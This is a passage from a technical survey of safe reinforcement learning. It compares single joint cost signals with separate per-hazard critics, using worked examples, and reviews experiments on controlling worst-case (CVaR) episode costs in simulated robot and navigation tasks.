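A decisive experiment would compare CPO and SRPL with these agents, all trained on the same task with the same cost limit:

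| Agent | Change from plain CPO | What it would mean if it matched SRPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger policy | Extra hidden units, as many as the forecasting network has | Network size explains the gain |
| Forecast as a training task | The policy network also learns to predict steps to cost, but receives no forecast as input | Better features explain the gain, and the input is unnecessary |
| Forecast for the critics only | The critics receive the forecast and the policy does not | The gain comes through the critics |
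| Scalar from past data | The agent receives one minus the probability in the last bin | A distribution is unnecessary |

One test would be to train a new policy, which receives only the state, to imitate the trained SRPL agent. If the new policy matched the agent's return and cost, that would confirm that the forecast isn't needed after training. If it failed even with a large network and plenty of data, the forecast would be providing information that the policy network can't easily compute from the state.

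A further test should hide part of the state, for example by letting obstacles move out of view. It would compare a policy given a forecast computed from the current observation with one given a forecast computed from the last ten, and include a control policy that receives those ten observations directly. If only the ten-observation forecast helped, the benefit would come from new information. If the control policy then performed as well as the policy with that forecast after longer training, the observations would be enough, and the forecast would only be a convenient summary of them.

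The experiment would need more seeds than usual. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3, as in the sensor comparison, five seeds per agent give a standard error of 1.9 for the difference between two agents. Each agent would need about 36 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 at the 5% significance level.

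## Can one number capture several hazards acting together?

One number can capture the combined risk of several hazards if the cost signal defines that risk, because a single critic can then learn about all the hazards together. If a designer instead computes one number per hazard, those numbers do not, in general, determine the combined risk. Three small examples illustrate this problem.

### Two brakes with a 5% chance of failure each

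A delivery robot has a main brake and a backup brake, and each fails on 5% of trips. The expected number of failures per trip is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, because expected values add whether or not the events are related. The other columns of the table depend on how the failures are related. In the last column, a single failure costs 1 for the repair, and a double failure costs 20 because the robot crashes.

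| How the brakes fail | Expected failures | At least one fails | Both fail | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always together | 0.10 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Independently | 0.10 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.145 |
| Never together | 0.10 | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |

If the environment emits a cost of 1 for each failed brake, a perfect cost critic predicts 0.10 in every row and misses a tenfold difference in expected cost. The designer can fix this by adding a cost for double failures. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal 1 when their respective brakes fail, the signal $c_1 + c_2 + 18\,c_1 c_2$ is 20 for a double failure, and a single critic trained on it would predict the values in the last column. Two critics, one for each brake, would each predict 0.05 in every row, so the designer would still need a third channel for double failures.

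The choice of signal can reverse the safety ranking. The brakes that always fail together rank as safest under a cost of 1 for any trip with at least one failure, but as most dangerous under the cost that includes the conjunction.

A correct signal can still be hard to learn from when double failures are rare. If the failures are independent, 1,000 trips contain 2.5 double failures on average, with an 8% chance of none.

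Engineers face the same issue with joint chance constraints, which cap the probability that any of several hazards occurs. A common approach is to split the cap between the hazards. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) does this with Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability of at least one event by the sum of the separate probabilities. Splitting a joint cap of 10% equally between two brakes gives each a cap of 5%. This is safe but can be too strict. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that splitting can be conservative even when the hazards are independent and the designer divides the cap optimally. For two independent brakes the loss is tiny, since each could fail on 5.13% of trips without exceeding the joint cap. If the brakes always fail together, each could fail on 10%.

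*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes an alternative that loses nothing. If $h_i$ is positive when hazard $i$ occurs, a single constraint on the largest of them is equivalent to the joint constraint:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_i h_i \le 0\Big) \ge \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the required probability of avoiding every hazard. One number is more accurate than several because the designer combines the hazards before computing the probability.

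Adding up probabilities over time can similarly overstate risk. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, where it would stay for 20 steps. Its probabilities of being in the zone at each step sum to 20%. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compared such a sum with an exact treatment on a simulated vehicle and found the sum conservative for both choosing and evaluating policies. A safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues avoids the double counting because its recursion stops at the first failure.

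### Merging violations of different sizes

When violations have sizes, the designer also has to decide how a large violation compares with several small ones. The Constraint Aggregation Function, whose recursion appeared earlier, starts from a merged score. For $m$ constraints, Hao and colleagues define it as

$$H = \frac{1}{\vartheta}\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\vartheta g_i^+}\Big) - \frac{1}{\vartheta}\log(m+1),$$

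where $g_i^+$ is the size of violation $i$, or zero if the constraint holds. The sensitivity $\vartheta$ controls how much the largest violation dominates. The table compares one violation of size 2 with two violations of size 1.43.

| Merging rule | Violations (2, 0) | Violations (1.43, 1.43) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2 | 2.86 |
| Hao and colleagues' rule, sensitivity 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Hao and colleagues' rule, sensitivity 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
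| Hao and colleagues' rule, sensitivity 5 | 1.78 | 1.35 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1.43 |

The pair of violations scores worse under the sum, while the single violation scores worse under the maximum. With a sensitivity of 1, Hao and colleagues' rule gives both cases the same score, so a critic trained on that score gets no signal to distinguish them. This is a problem only if the designer thinks one case is worse than the other.

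The rule preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe, because $H$ is zero exactly when every constraint holds. Its scale is less dependable, because it changes with the number of constraints. If the designer adds seven more constraints and the agent satisfies all of them, the score for the single violation of size 2 falls from 1.14 to 0.49, even though the situation is no safer. The violations also have to be in comparable units, since otherwise a metre of overrun would count the same as a degree of tilt.

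### Two lanes with an obstacle in each

The third example concerns critics that assume the agent will act as safely as possible. A car on a two-lane road is travelling too fast to stop. One obstacle blocks the left lane and another blocks the right. Hitting either one incurs a cost of 1.

| Policy | Expected cost, left obstacle | Expected cost, right obstacle | Expected cost, both hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
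| Always take the left lane | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always take the right lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best policy for each column | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two best-case critics, one for each obstacle, predict that the car can avoid a collision. Each prediction is correct for its own obstacle, but the first depends on the car going right and the second on it going left. A single best-case critic trained on the combined hazard predicts that a crash is certain.

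In the first three rows, the two separate costs add up to the combined cost. This is true for any fixed policy, in any environment, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values:

$$Q^{\pi}_{C_1 + C_2}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_{C_1}(s,a) + Q^{\pi}_{C_2}(s,a)$$

If the designer only wants to limit the total cost, one critic for the current policy's summed cost can express that limit as well as separate critics for each hazard can.

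For reachability values, which give the worst violation ahead, the corresponding rule is to take the maximum. A fixed policy in a deterministic environment produces only one trajectory, so the worst violation overall is the larger of the worst violations for each hazard. This rule holds in the first two rows but fails for the coin toss, where the larger of the two separate values is 0.5 even though the car is certain to hit something.

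Neither rule works for the last row. In a deterministic setting, the general relation is

$$\max_i\, \min_{\pi} V_i^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\, \max_i V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

The left side allows a different policy for each hazard, while the right side requires one policy for all of them. Separate best-case values can therefore overstate how safe a situation is, but they never understate it.

The same distinction applies to the feasible sets that Yu and colleagues use. For a fixed policy, the states feasible for both hazards are exactly the overlap of the two feasible sets. The largest feasible set for each hazard assumes the safest policy for that hazard, so the overlap of the two largest sets can also contain states from which no policy avoids both hazards. The car's position in front of the two obstacles is one such state.

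### Pairwise safety in fleets and airspace

Control engineers have run into this problem in safety filters. A control barrier function uses the system's state to determine which actions keep it safe. With several such functions, the system needs an action that all of them permit. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that two constraints may each have a safe correction when no single correction satisfies both. *SafeSpace* (2026), which combines several known safe sets, has to require that the agent can satisfy the active constraints at the same time.

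*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) uses a single number, the margin, to measure whether a drone can satisfy several constraints at once. Each constraint permits only some accelerations, and the drone's motors can produce only some of those. The margin is positive when at least one acceleration within the motors' limits satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, and negative when none satisfies them. In a controlled example, an ordinary filter chose a command that led to a state where the drone could satisfy either of two constraints but not both. A controller that used the margin kept it positive. In a more demanding task, this controller intervened before the ordinary filter ran out of permitted actions, and completed the task. The margin captures a compound risk because Yang and He compute it from all the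 constraints together.

Evaluating safety jointly requires much more computation as the number of hazards grows. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that finding the best policy for an aircraft near several intruders requires one decision problem that includes them all, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of intruders. If one intruder can be in 1,000 relative positions, three can be in a billion combinations. The paper therefore solves the problem for each intruder separately and, for each action, uses the value for the most threatening one. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this kind of merging a low-fidelity approximation of the true joint value and trains a neural network to correct it.

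Merging the values of actions, as the aircraft does, is better than merging the values of states, but it can still detect a conflict too late. When the car must pick a lane, the left lane is bad for one obstacle and the right lane is bad for the other, so the merged values correctly show that both actions lead to a crash. One step earlier, the car could still have turned off the road. But each critic assigns a safe value to driving on, because the car could still avoid the one obstacle that critic covers. The merged value is therefore also safe, so the car drives on.

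Methods for fleets of vehicles often define safety separately for each pair anyway. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), on uncrewed boats, intersects the safe sets for each pair because a single function for the whole fleet is hard to find. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) computes a reachability value for each pair of vehicles, assuming that both try to move apart. As in the two-lane problem, a vehicle between two others might then have to move right to stay safe from one and left to stay safe from the other.

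### Keeping a value for each destination

Combining tasks can work if the agent stores more than one best-case number. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) builds on a method that learns a separate value for every destination, including those that are bad for the task. To combine two tasks with "and", the agent takes the lower of the two values for each destination and heads for the destination with the highest resulting value.

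Suppose the two destinations are the ends of the left and right lanes. For avoiding the left obstacle, the left destination has a value of −1 and the right has 0. For avoiding the right obstacle, the values are reversed. The lower value for each destination is −1, so the agent correctly finds no safe choice. Taking the best value for each task first would have given 0 for both, wrongly suggesting that a safe choice exists. Keeping the destinations separate works because choosing a destination largely fixes what the agent will do, so the values it compares belong to the same plan.

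Leahy and colleagues add penalties for passing through undesirable regions on the way. The penalty for each worse kind of behaviour is $C_p$ times as large as the one before. In a deterministic environment, $C_p$ is the number of extra steps the agent may take to avoid a bad region. If the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1 and $C_p$ is 20, the penalty is 2 for passing through a bad region and 40 for passing through one of the worst regions.

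In one version, the penalties for regions on the way are the same for every task, so all tasks share the same best route to a destination. Another version adds a heavier penalty for regions that a particular task forbids. The best route can then differ between tasks, and the two-lane problem could return if each route crosses a region that only one of the tasks forbids. The proofs also assume deterministic dynamics.

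### A budget for each hazard

Separate channels let the designer set a limit for each hazard. Under a single limit of 25 on broken vases plus steps in the forbidden zone, a robot can break 25 vases as long as it never enters the zone. If the designer instead allows 5 broken vases and 20 steps in the zone, the same robot exceeds the vase limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar describe such an extension of their budget-conditioned method in an appendix, with the example of a robot that has to avoid collisions and keep its battery charged. The agent carries a vector of budgets $(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N)$, one for each cost, and updates each of them by the single-cost rule. A separate critic for each cost learns the lowest expected future cost. The safe states and permitted actions are then intersections:

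$$S(\boldsymbol\delta) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{N}\{s : V^*_{C_i}(s) \le \delta_i\}, \qquad A(s,\boldsymbol\delta) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{N}\{a : Q^*_{C_i}(s,a) \le \delta_i\}$$

These are best-case values, so the two-lane problem applies. If the budget for each obstacle is 0, the car's position is in the safe set, because both lowest costs are 0. But the left lane exceeds the first budget and the right lane exceeds the second, so no action is permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this cannot happen in a safe state when there is only one cost, because the action with the lowest cost is always permitted. When there are several costs, different actions may minimize them. If a permitted action exists at every step, their proof of the cost limit applies to each cost separately.

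The problem may not show up in training, because for each recorded step the algorithm samples budgets large enough to permit the recorded action. The agent therefore trains only with budgets that permit at least one action, and its training data would not cover a car that reaches the obstacles with two budgets near 0.

The intersection can also be too strict. Suppose each budget is 0.5. A car that chooses its lane by coin toss hits each obstacle half the time, which meets both limits exactly. The rule forbids this because each lane has a cost of 1 for one of the obstacles, which is over budget.

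An exact method would need to represent which combinations of costs a single policy can achieve. For the car, the possible pairs lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The separate critics give (0, 0), which no policy can achieve. For a particular pair of budgets, it would be enough to know whether some policy meets both, but an agent whose budgets change as it acts needs the whole line. Brahmanage and Kumar report no experiment with several costs, so it is unclear how often the difference between the critics' estimates and the achievable costs matters in practice.

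### Objective Suppression

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, did test separate critics on tasks with two hazards. They require the expected future cost of each hazard to stay below a threshold in every state and action the agent can reach, not just on average. Their method, Objective Suppression, makes the task reward count for less wherever the critics predict danger. The policy update reinforces an action in proportion to

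$$e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_{C_i}}\,Q_R \;-\; \sum_i w_i\,Q_{C_i}^2,$$

where $Q_R$ is the predicted return, $Q_{C_i}$ is the predicted cost of hazard $i$, and $\kappa$ and $w_i$ are tuning constants. With $\kappa = 3$ and a predicted cost of 0.05 for each of two hazards, the reward keeps 74% of its weight. With costs of 0.5 and 0, it keeps 22%.

Although the critics are separate, the weight on the reward depends only on the sum of their predictions, so it would be 74% for the delivery robot whether its brakes always failed together or never did. Zhou and colleagues want the weight to approximate the probability that no hazard occurs, and they state that this probability is at least the product of the chances of avoiding each hazard. For the two brakes, the product is $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$, but if the brakes never fail together, the true probability is lower, at 90%. This error does not affect the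 algorithm, which uses the exponential instead of the product, but the example shows that the hazards' separate probabilities do not determine their joint probability.

Zhou and colleagues combine their method with Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when any critic's prediction exceeds a threshold. This rule can also miss small dangers that add up. If twenty independent hazards each had a 4% chance of occurring, none would exceed a 5% threshold, yet the chance of at least one occurring would be 56%.

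In the first test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted penalties in the reward | 1,134 | 69.70 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| With Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |

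Objective Suppression reduced collisions by a third or more but did not reduce collapses. The setting with the fewest collisions had the most collapses, although the spreads across seeds overlap. Oddly, this setting used the smaller $\kappa$, which suppresses the reward less.

The two hazards conflicted most clearly in Recovery RL, whose recovery policy minimises a weighted sum of them. Zhou and colleagues found the weight on collapsing extremely hard to tune. The robot ignored obstacles when the weight was too high and tended to collapse in front of them when it was too low.

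In a driving simulator with three seeds, adding Objective Suppression to Recovery RL reduced collisions from 0.24 to 0.078 and lane departures from 33.4 to 13.0. Task reward, which measures progress along the route, also fell by a third, from 124.8 to 83.2, so some of the reduction in collisions and lane departures came from driving less. Per unit of reward, collisions still fell by about half and lane departures by about 40%. On the company's own driving data, the collision rate improved by only 2%, while harsh braking improved by 38%.

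These results support how the method balances reward against danger. They do not show whether separate critics were necessary, because Recovery RL already used separate critics and no baseline had one critic for a jointly defined cost.

### SafeDiSTL

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) keeps a single joint cost and divides it among agents instead of hazards. In one of its tasks, three robots push a package around obstacles. If the package hits something, a cost shared equally by the team does not show which robot should change course.

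In SafeDiSTL, the cost of an episode is the worst violation of any safety condition at any step. The method spreads this cost over the episode by assigning each step the amount by which it raises the worst violation so far. If the violations at four successive steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the step costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5. The method then divides each step's cost among the robots according to how strongly each robot's action at that step influenced the worst violation of the episode, which it calculates by differentiating through the simulator.

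Suppose the joint cost is 0.2 and the three robots' shares of the influence are 60%, 20% and 20%. SafeDiSTL multiplies each share by the joint cost and by the number of robots, so the robots receive costs of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.12, and the team average stays at 0.2. The multiplier still depends on the original joint cost, so dividing the cost does not change the limit.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with an equal split of the same cost, using six seeds. They tested the equal split with two methods of updating the multiplier, one using fixed steps and the other using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team reached its goal without a violation. In the navigation task, four agents must pass through gaps between obstacles while staying within communication range of one another.

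| Task | Equal split, fixed steps | Equal split, Adam | Split by influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package, one obstacle | 0.2% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Package, two obstacles | 0.2% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Package, three obstacles | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Navigation | 2.6% | 0.4% | 43.9% |

The joint cost defined the danger correctly in every column, but the agents learned much better when the algorithm also gave them information about who could reduce it. Agents may therefore need more than a correct definition of compound risk to learn well.

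SafeDiSTL's lead in success rate over MAPPO-L, an established multi-agent Lagrangian method, fell from 28.6 percentage points with one obstacle to 1.3 with three. MAPPO-L's own success rate fell from 7.0% to 2.2%. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided violations less often than MAPPO-L did (17.4% of episodes versus 21.2%).

In a third task, the agents controlled how much traffic entered a city centre. Vehicles completed 71.4% as many trips under SafeDiSTL as under agents trained without a constraint, and 78.6% as many under the equal split (with fixed steps). Both methods almost eliminated the time above the centre's limit, so dividing the cost by influence did not help here.

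The method needs a differentiable simulator, which is difficult when objects collide. It also measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot pushing the package away from an obstacle may receive a larger share of the cost than one doing nothing.

### One harm score for a language model

Training a language model to be both helpful and harmless involves the same choice. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises Safe RLHF, an influential method that uses people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit and staying close to its original behaviour. Later variants replace the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution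 of costs.

The cost model takes the whole prompt and response as input, so it can learn that two details are harmful together even if each is harmless alone. For example, a response that gives someone's home address or describes their daily routine may be harmless, but one that does both could help a stalker. The cost model can learn this only if the people comparing responses notice the combined harm.

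*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises how Safe RLHF learns the score, because when people compare two harmless responses, the cost model still has to give one a higher cost. The paper shows two safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, while the paper's own model scored them at 0.05 and 0.35. That model also outputs a single score, and the improvement comes from better labels and training rather than more channels.

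*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies the alternative, with several learned constraints and a threshold for each, so the language model cannot offset more of one harm with less of another. Suppose one model has an average privacy cost of 0.2 and no cost for dangerous advice, and another has 0.1 for each. Both meet a limit of 0.2 on the sum, but only the second meets separate limits of 0.1. Separate constraints could still miss the stalking example if its scores for privacy and dangerous advice were both low. Neither paper compares a single cost model with several constraints on the same data, so the case for either in language models rests on these arguments.

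### What separate channels cost

Every extra channel needs a limit and usually a critic and a multiplier, along with enough data to train them. For language models, this can be a serious burden. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF already has to train three models (the reward model, the cost model and the language model itself), which takes a lot of memory and computation. Covering combinations of hazards is harder still, because ten hazards form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

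More channels can also make the policy harder to train. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies redundant and conflicting constraints as two difficult cases. If two constraints penalise nearly the same behaviour, the policy update counts that behaviour twice and the agent may become too cautious. If they push the policy in opposite directions, their effects can cancel. For example, updates of (1, 0) and (−1, 0.1) add up to (0, 0.1), which barely changes the policy although both hazards remain. The paper's remedy adjusts the constraints' gradients before combining them and works with Lagrangian methods in general. A merged cost fixes in advance how much each hazard counts, though it does not remove a real conflict like the one between collisions and collapses.

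Separate channels also cover only the hazards that someone has listed, as does a sum of listed violations. A single cost based on the outcome, such as the repair bill after each trip, can include hazards and combinations that nobody anticipated, but the critic can learn about them only after the damage has occurred.

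## Does richer safety information prevent the worst episodes?

The policy from the earlier example has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Its mean cost of 10 satisfies a limit of 25 on expected cost, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100. Tetteh and Fleming ask whether trained agents behave like this, and whether anything can bring their worst episodes within budget while they still do their task. They tried reachability critics, a remaining budget and quantile critics, so their results are relevant to several views.

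No policy with a mean cost of 10 can have a worse tail than this one. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes cannot account for more than the whole mean:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon} \le \frac{\text{mean cost}}{\varepsilon}$$

Keswani and colleagues use a version of this bound to argue against limits on expected cost, since a policy with a mean cost of 25 could average 250 in its worst tenth of episodes. A designer can also use the bound to limit the cost of the worst episodes. Keeping the mean at or below 2.5 ensures that the worst tenth average 25 or less, however the costs are distributed.

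Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of the worst tenth of its episodes is within the budget of 25. To measure this, they run the trained policy for 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs.

### Five standard algorithms on navigation tasks

The first study covers CPO, FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) and Lagrangian versions of three common learning algorithms, SAC, TRPO and PPO. All five limit expected cost.

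| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
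| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst-tenth cost ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only the CPO row resembles the opening example. CPO's worst tenth of episodes contributes 13.9 of its mean cost of 19, which leaves an average of less than 6 for the other 90%. In the other eight rows, even the mean is over budget, so those agents failed to meet the constraint they had, and high costs in their worst episodes are unsurprising.

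A later experiment on PointPush1 gives a clearer case. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 overall and 76 in its worst tenth of episodes, so those episodes accounted for about 95% of its total cost. Tetteh and Fleming report a worst-tenth cost of 10.2 times the mean for another agent on this task. The bound caps that ratio at 10, so the excess presumably comes from rounding the mean.

### Thirty-eight runs with stronger constraints

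Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with one seed for each configuration.

| Family | Runs | How it differs from an ordinary Lagrangian agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility gating | 13 | A reachability critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. Some versions maximise return only where the critic predicts safety. |
| Budget as state | 4 | The agent has the remaining budget and the penalty of Sauté RL. |
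| Tail-driven multiplier | 12 | The critic still predicts expected cost, but the multiplier responds to the worst recent episodes or to their mean plus a multiple of their spread. |
| Quantile critic | 9 | The critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy update penalises the highest ones. |

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. This finding rests on 17 fully evaluated policies, one of them unconstrained. Tetteh and Fleming repeated the last two families on PointButton1, where return was near zero at every setting and the worst-tenth cost was between 200 and 420.

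They suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot has to pass through, so penalizing danger also penalizes progress, but this can't be the whole explanation. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that stood still outside them would have a return of about zero and no cost. An agent with the same return and a worst-tenth cost of 130 fails at the task and is still unsafe. These runs therefore look partly like failures of learning, and they don't show how much return a safe policy would have to give up.

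The runs are also weak tests of some of the views. The reachability critics learned from a binary violation signal, without the graded distances they need to learn from near misses. The Sauté-style runs kept the fixed penalty, which gives an agent that is already over budget no reason to avoid further cost. That could produce the kind of tail that Tetteh and Fleming measured.

The tail-driven multiplier had a different problem. It used the ten most recent training episodes, and the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so chance could move the multiplier a long way. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* argues that such estimates become unstable as the tail fraction shrinks, and proposes using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the episodes in a batch. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceed a limit $\ell$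 if $\mu$ is within the limit and

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\,\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2.$$

For a limit of 25, a mean of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the standard deviation can be at most 5. The policy in the opening example has a standard deviation of 30, so it fails the test. The method also adds the cost so far to the state, because the square of an episode's total cost depends on the costs already incurred. According to the paper, it was the only method tested that reliably met its limit on all three benchmark tasks. However, it limits only how often episodes go over budget, not by how much.

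### Running robots and OQ-SAC

Tetteh and Fleming had much better results on simulated running robots with Optimistic Quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC), an adaptation of McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC method. Each of its cost critics predicts 16 quantiles, and the policy update penalises the average of the top four, which estimates CVaR for the worst quarter of outcomes. During training, OQ-SAC keeps ORAC's optimistic exploration by shifting each action slightly. The multiplier is fixed for each task.

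The table compares OQ-SAC with two of the Lagrangian agents. Each cell gives the return and the worst-tenth cost. The first four tasks limit a robot's speed, and the other four are navigation tasks.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
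| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. It was tail-safe on four of five Walker2d seeds and narrowly missed on the fifth, at 28.3. No agent was tail-safe on any navigation task.

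The ablations suggest that something other than the quantile critic explains the success on running tasks. One variant penalised the average of all 16 quantiles, which is the expected cost. Another kept the CVaR penalty but removed the exploratory shift.

| Version | HalfCheetah: return / worst tenth | Hopper: return / worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full OQ-SAC | 2,868 / 0 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Expected-cost penalty | 2,948 / 0 | 1,246 / 0.5 |
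| No exploratory shift | 2,908 / 0 | 1,162 / 5.4 |

Both variants were tail-safe on every seed. They also had higher returns than the full version on Hopper, although returns there varied by 400 or more between seeds. The HalfCheetah returns aren't comparable because the full version trained for half as long. Tetteh and Fleming did not remove both components at once, so one of the two might still be needed.

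The fixed multiplier could plausibly explain OQ-SAC's low tail costs. An ordinary Lagrangian agent relaxes its penalty once mean cost drops below 25, but OQ-SAC never relaxes its penalty. On HalfCheetah, the multiplier is 25 and the return is about 2.9 per step, so one violation outweighs more than eight steps of reward. OQ-SAC's mean costs on the four running tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. A policy with a mean cost that low must also be safe in the tail, by the bound given earlier.

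If this is right, an expected-cost agent should also become tail-safe when its limit is low enough. Tetteh and Fleming tested this with one seed. SAC-Lagrangian reached a worst-tenth cost of 0 on HalfCheetah with a training limit of 10 and on Hopper with a limit of 5. Its HalfCheetah return was only 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's, so lowering the limit may give up more return than necessary. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah.

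Predicting a distribution wasn't enough either. Tetteh and Fleming implemented WCSAC with a critic that assumes future cost follows a normal distribution. WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was −683, and its worst-tenth cost averaged 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. Assuming a normal distribution can make the estimate of tail cost too low. WCSAC estimates CVaR for the worst tenth as the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, which gives about 63 for the policy in the opening example, where the true value is 100.

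### Are safe episodes also rewarding?

Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast by proposing that an agent can control its worst episodes when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran selected OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, every episode was within budget, and on Walker2d 99.5% were, with median returns above 2,900 in both cases. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return.

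If every episode of a policy is within budget, its worst tenth must be too, so the HalfCheetah figure restates the result without explaining it. Agents that still had very costly episodes provide better evidence. SAC-Lagrangian's episodes on HalfCheetah split into a low-cost group and a very high-cost group, with 85 of 200 episodes above ten times the budget. On PointButton1, the costs were spread out, and only 6 of 200 episodes were that high. An agent whose episodes already divide into good and bad ones may only need to produce more of the good ones. Tetteh and Fleming describe these patterns as associations, based on representative policies.

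They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 while keeping OQ-SAC's settings the same.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-tenth cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

Apart from the run with two hazards, which failed to learn the task, the tail worsens as hazards are added. But each row is a single training run. No setting was tail-safe, so the test does not show a task going from controllable to uncontrollable. The multiplier was also only 0.06, so one violation outweighed only about two steps of reward in the runs that earned about 27. A larger multiplier might have made the agent tail-safe with one hazard.

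The one-hazard row also shows how strict the criterion is. 90% of episodes were safe and had an average return of 28, but the policy still failed because the other 10% had an average cost of 40.9.

In Tetteh and Fleming's data, the tail is controllable in every task that limits speed and in none that involves navigation. The two kinds of task differ in many ways besides how often safe episodes are rewarded. For example, a running robot's cost depends on its own speed, while each navigation episode has a new layout. All the tasks have a single cost signal, so the study also can't show whether separate critics for separate hazards would help.

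### Navigation tasks where the tail can be controlled

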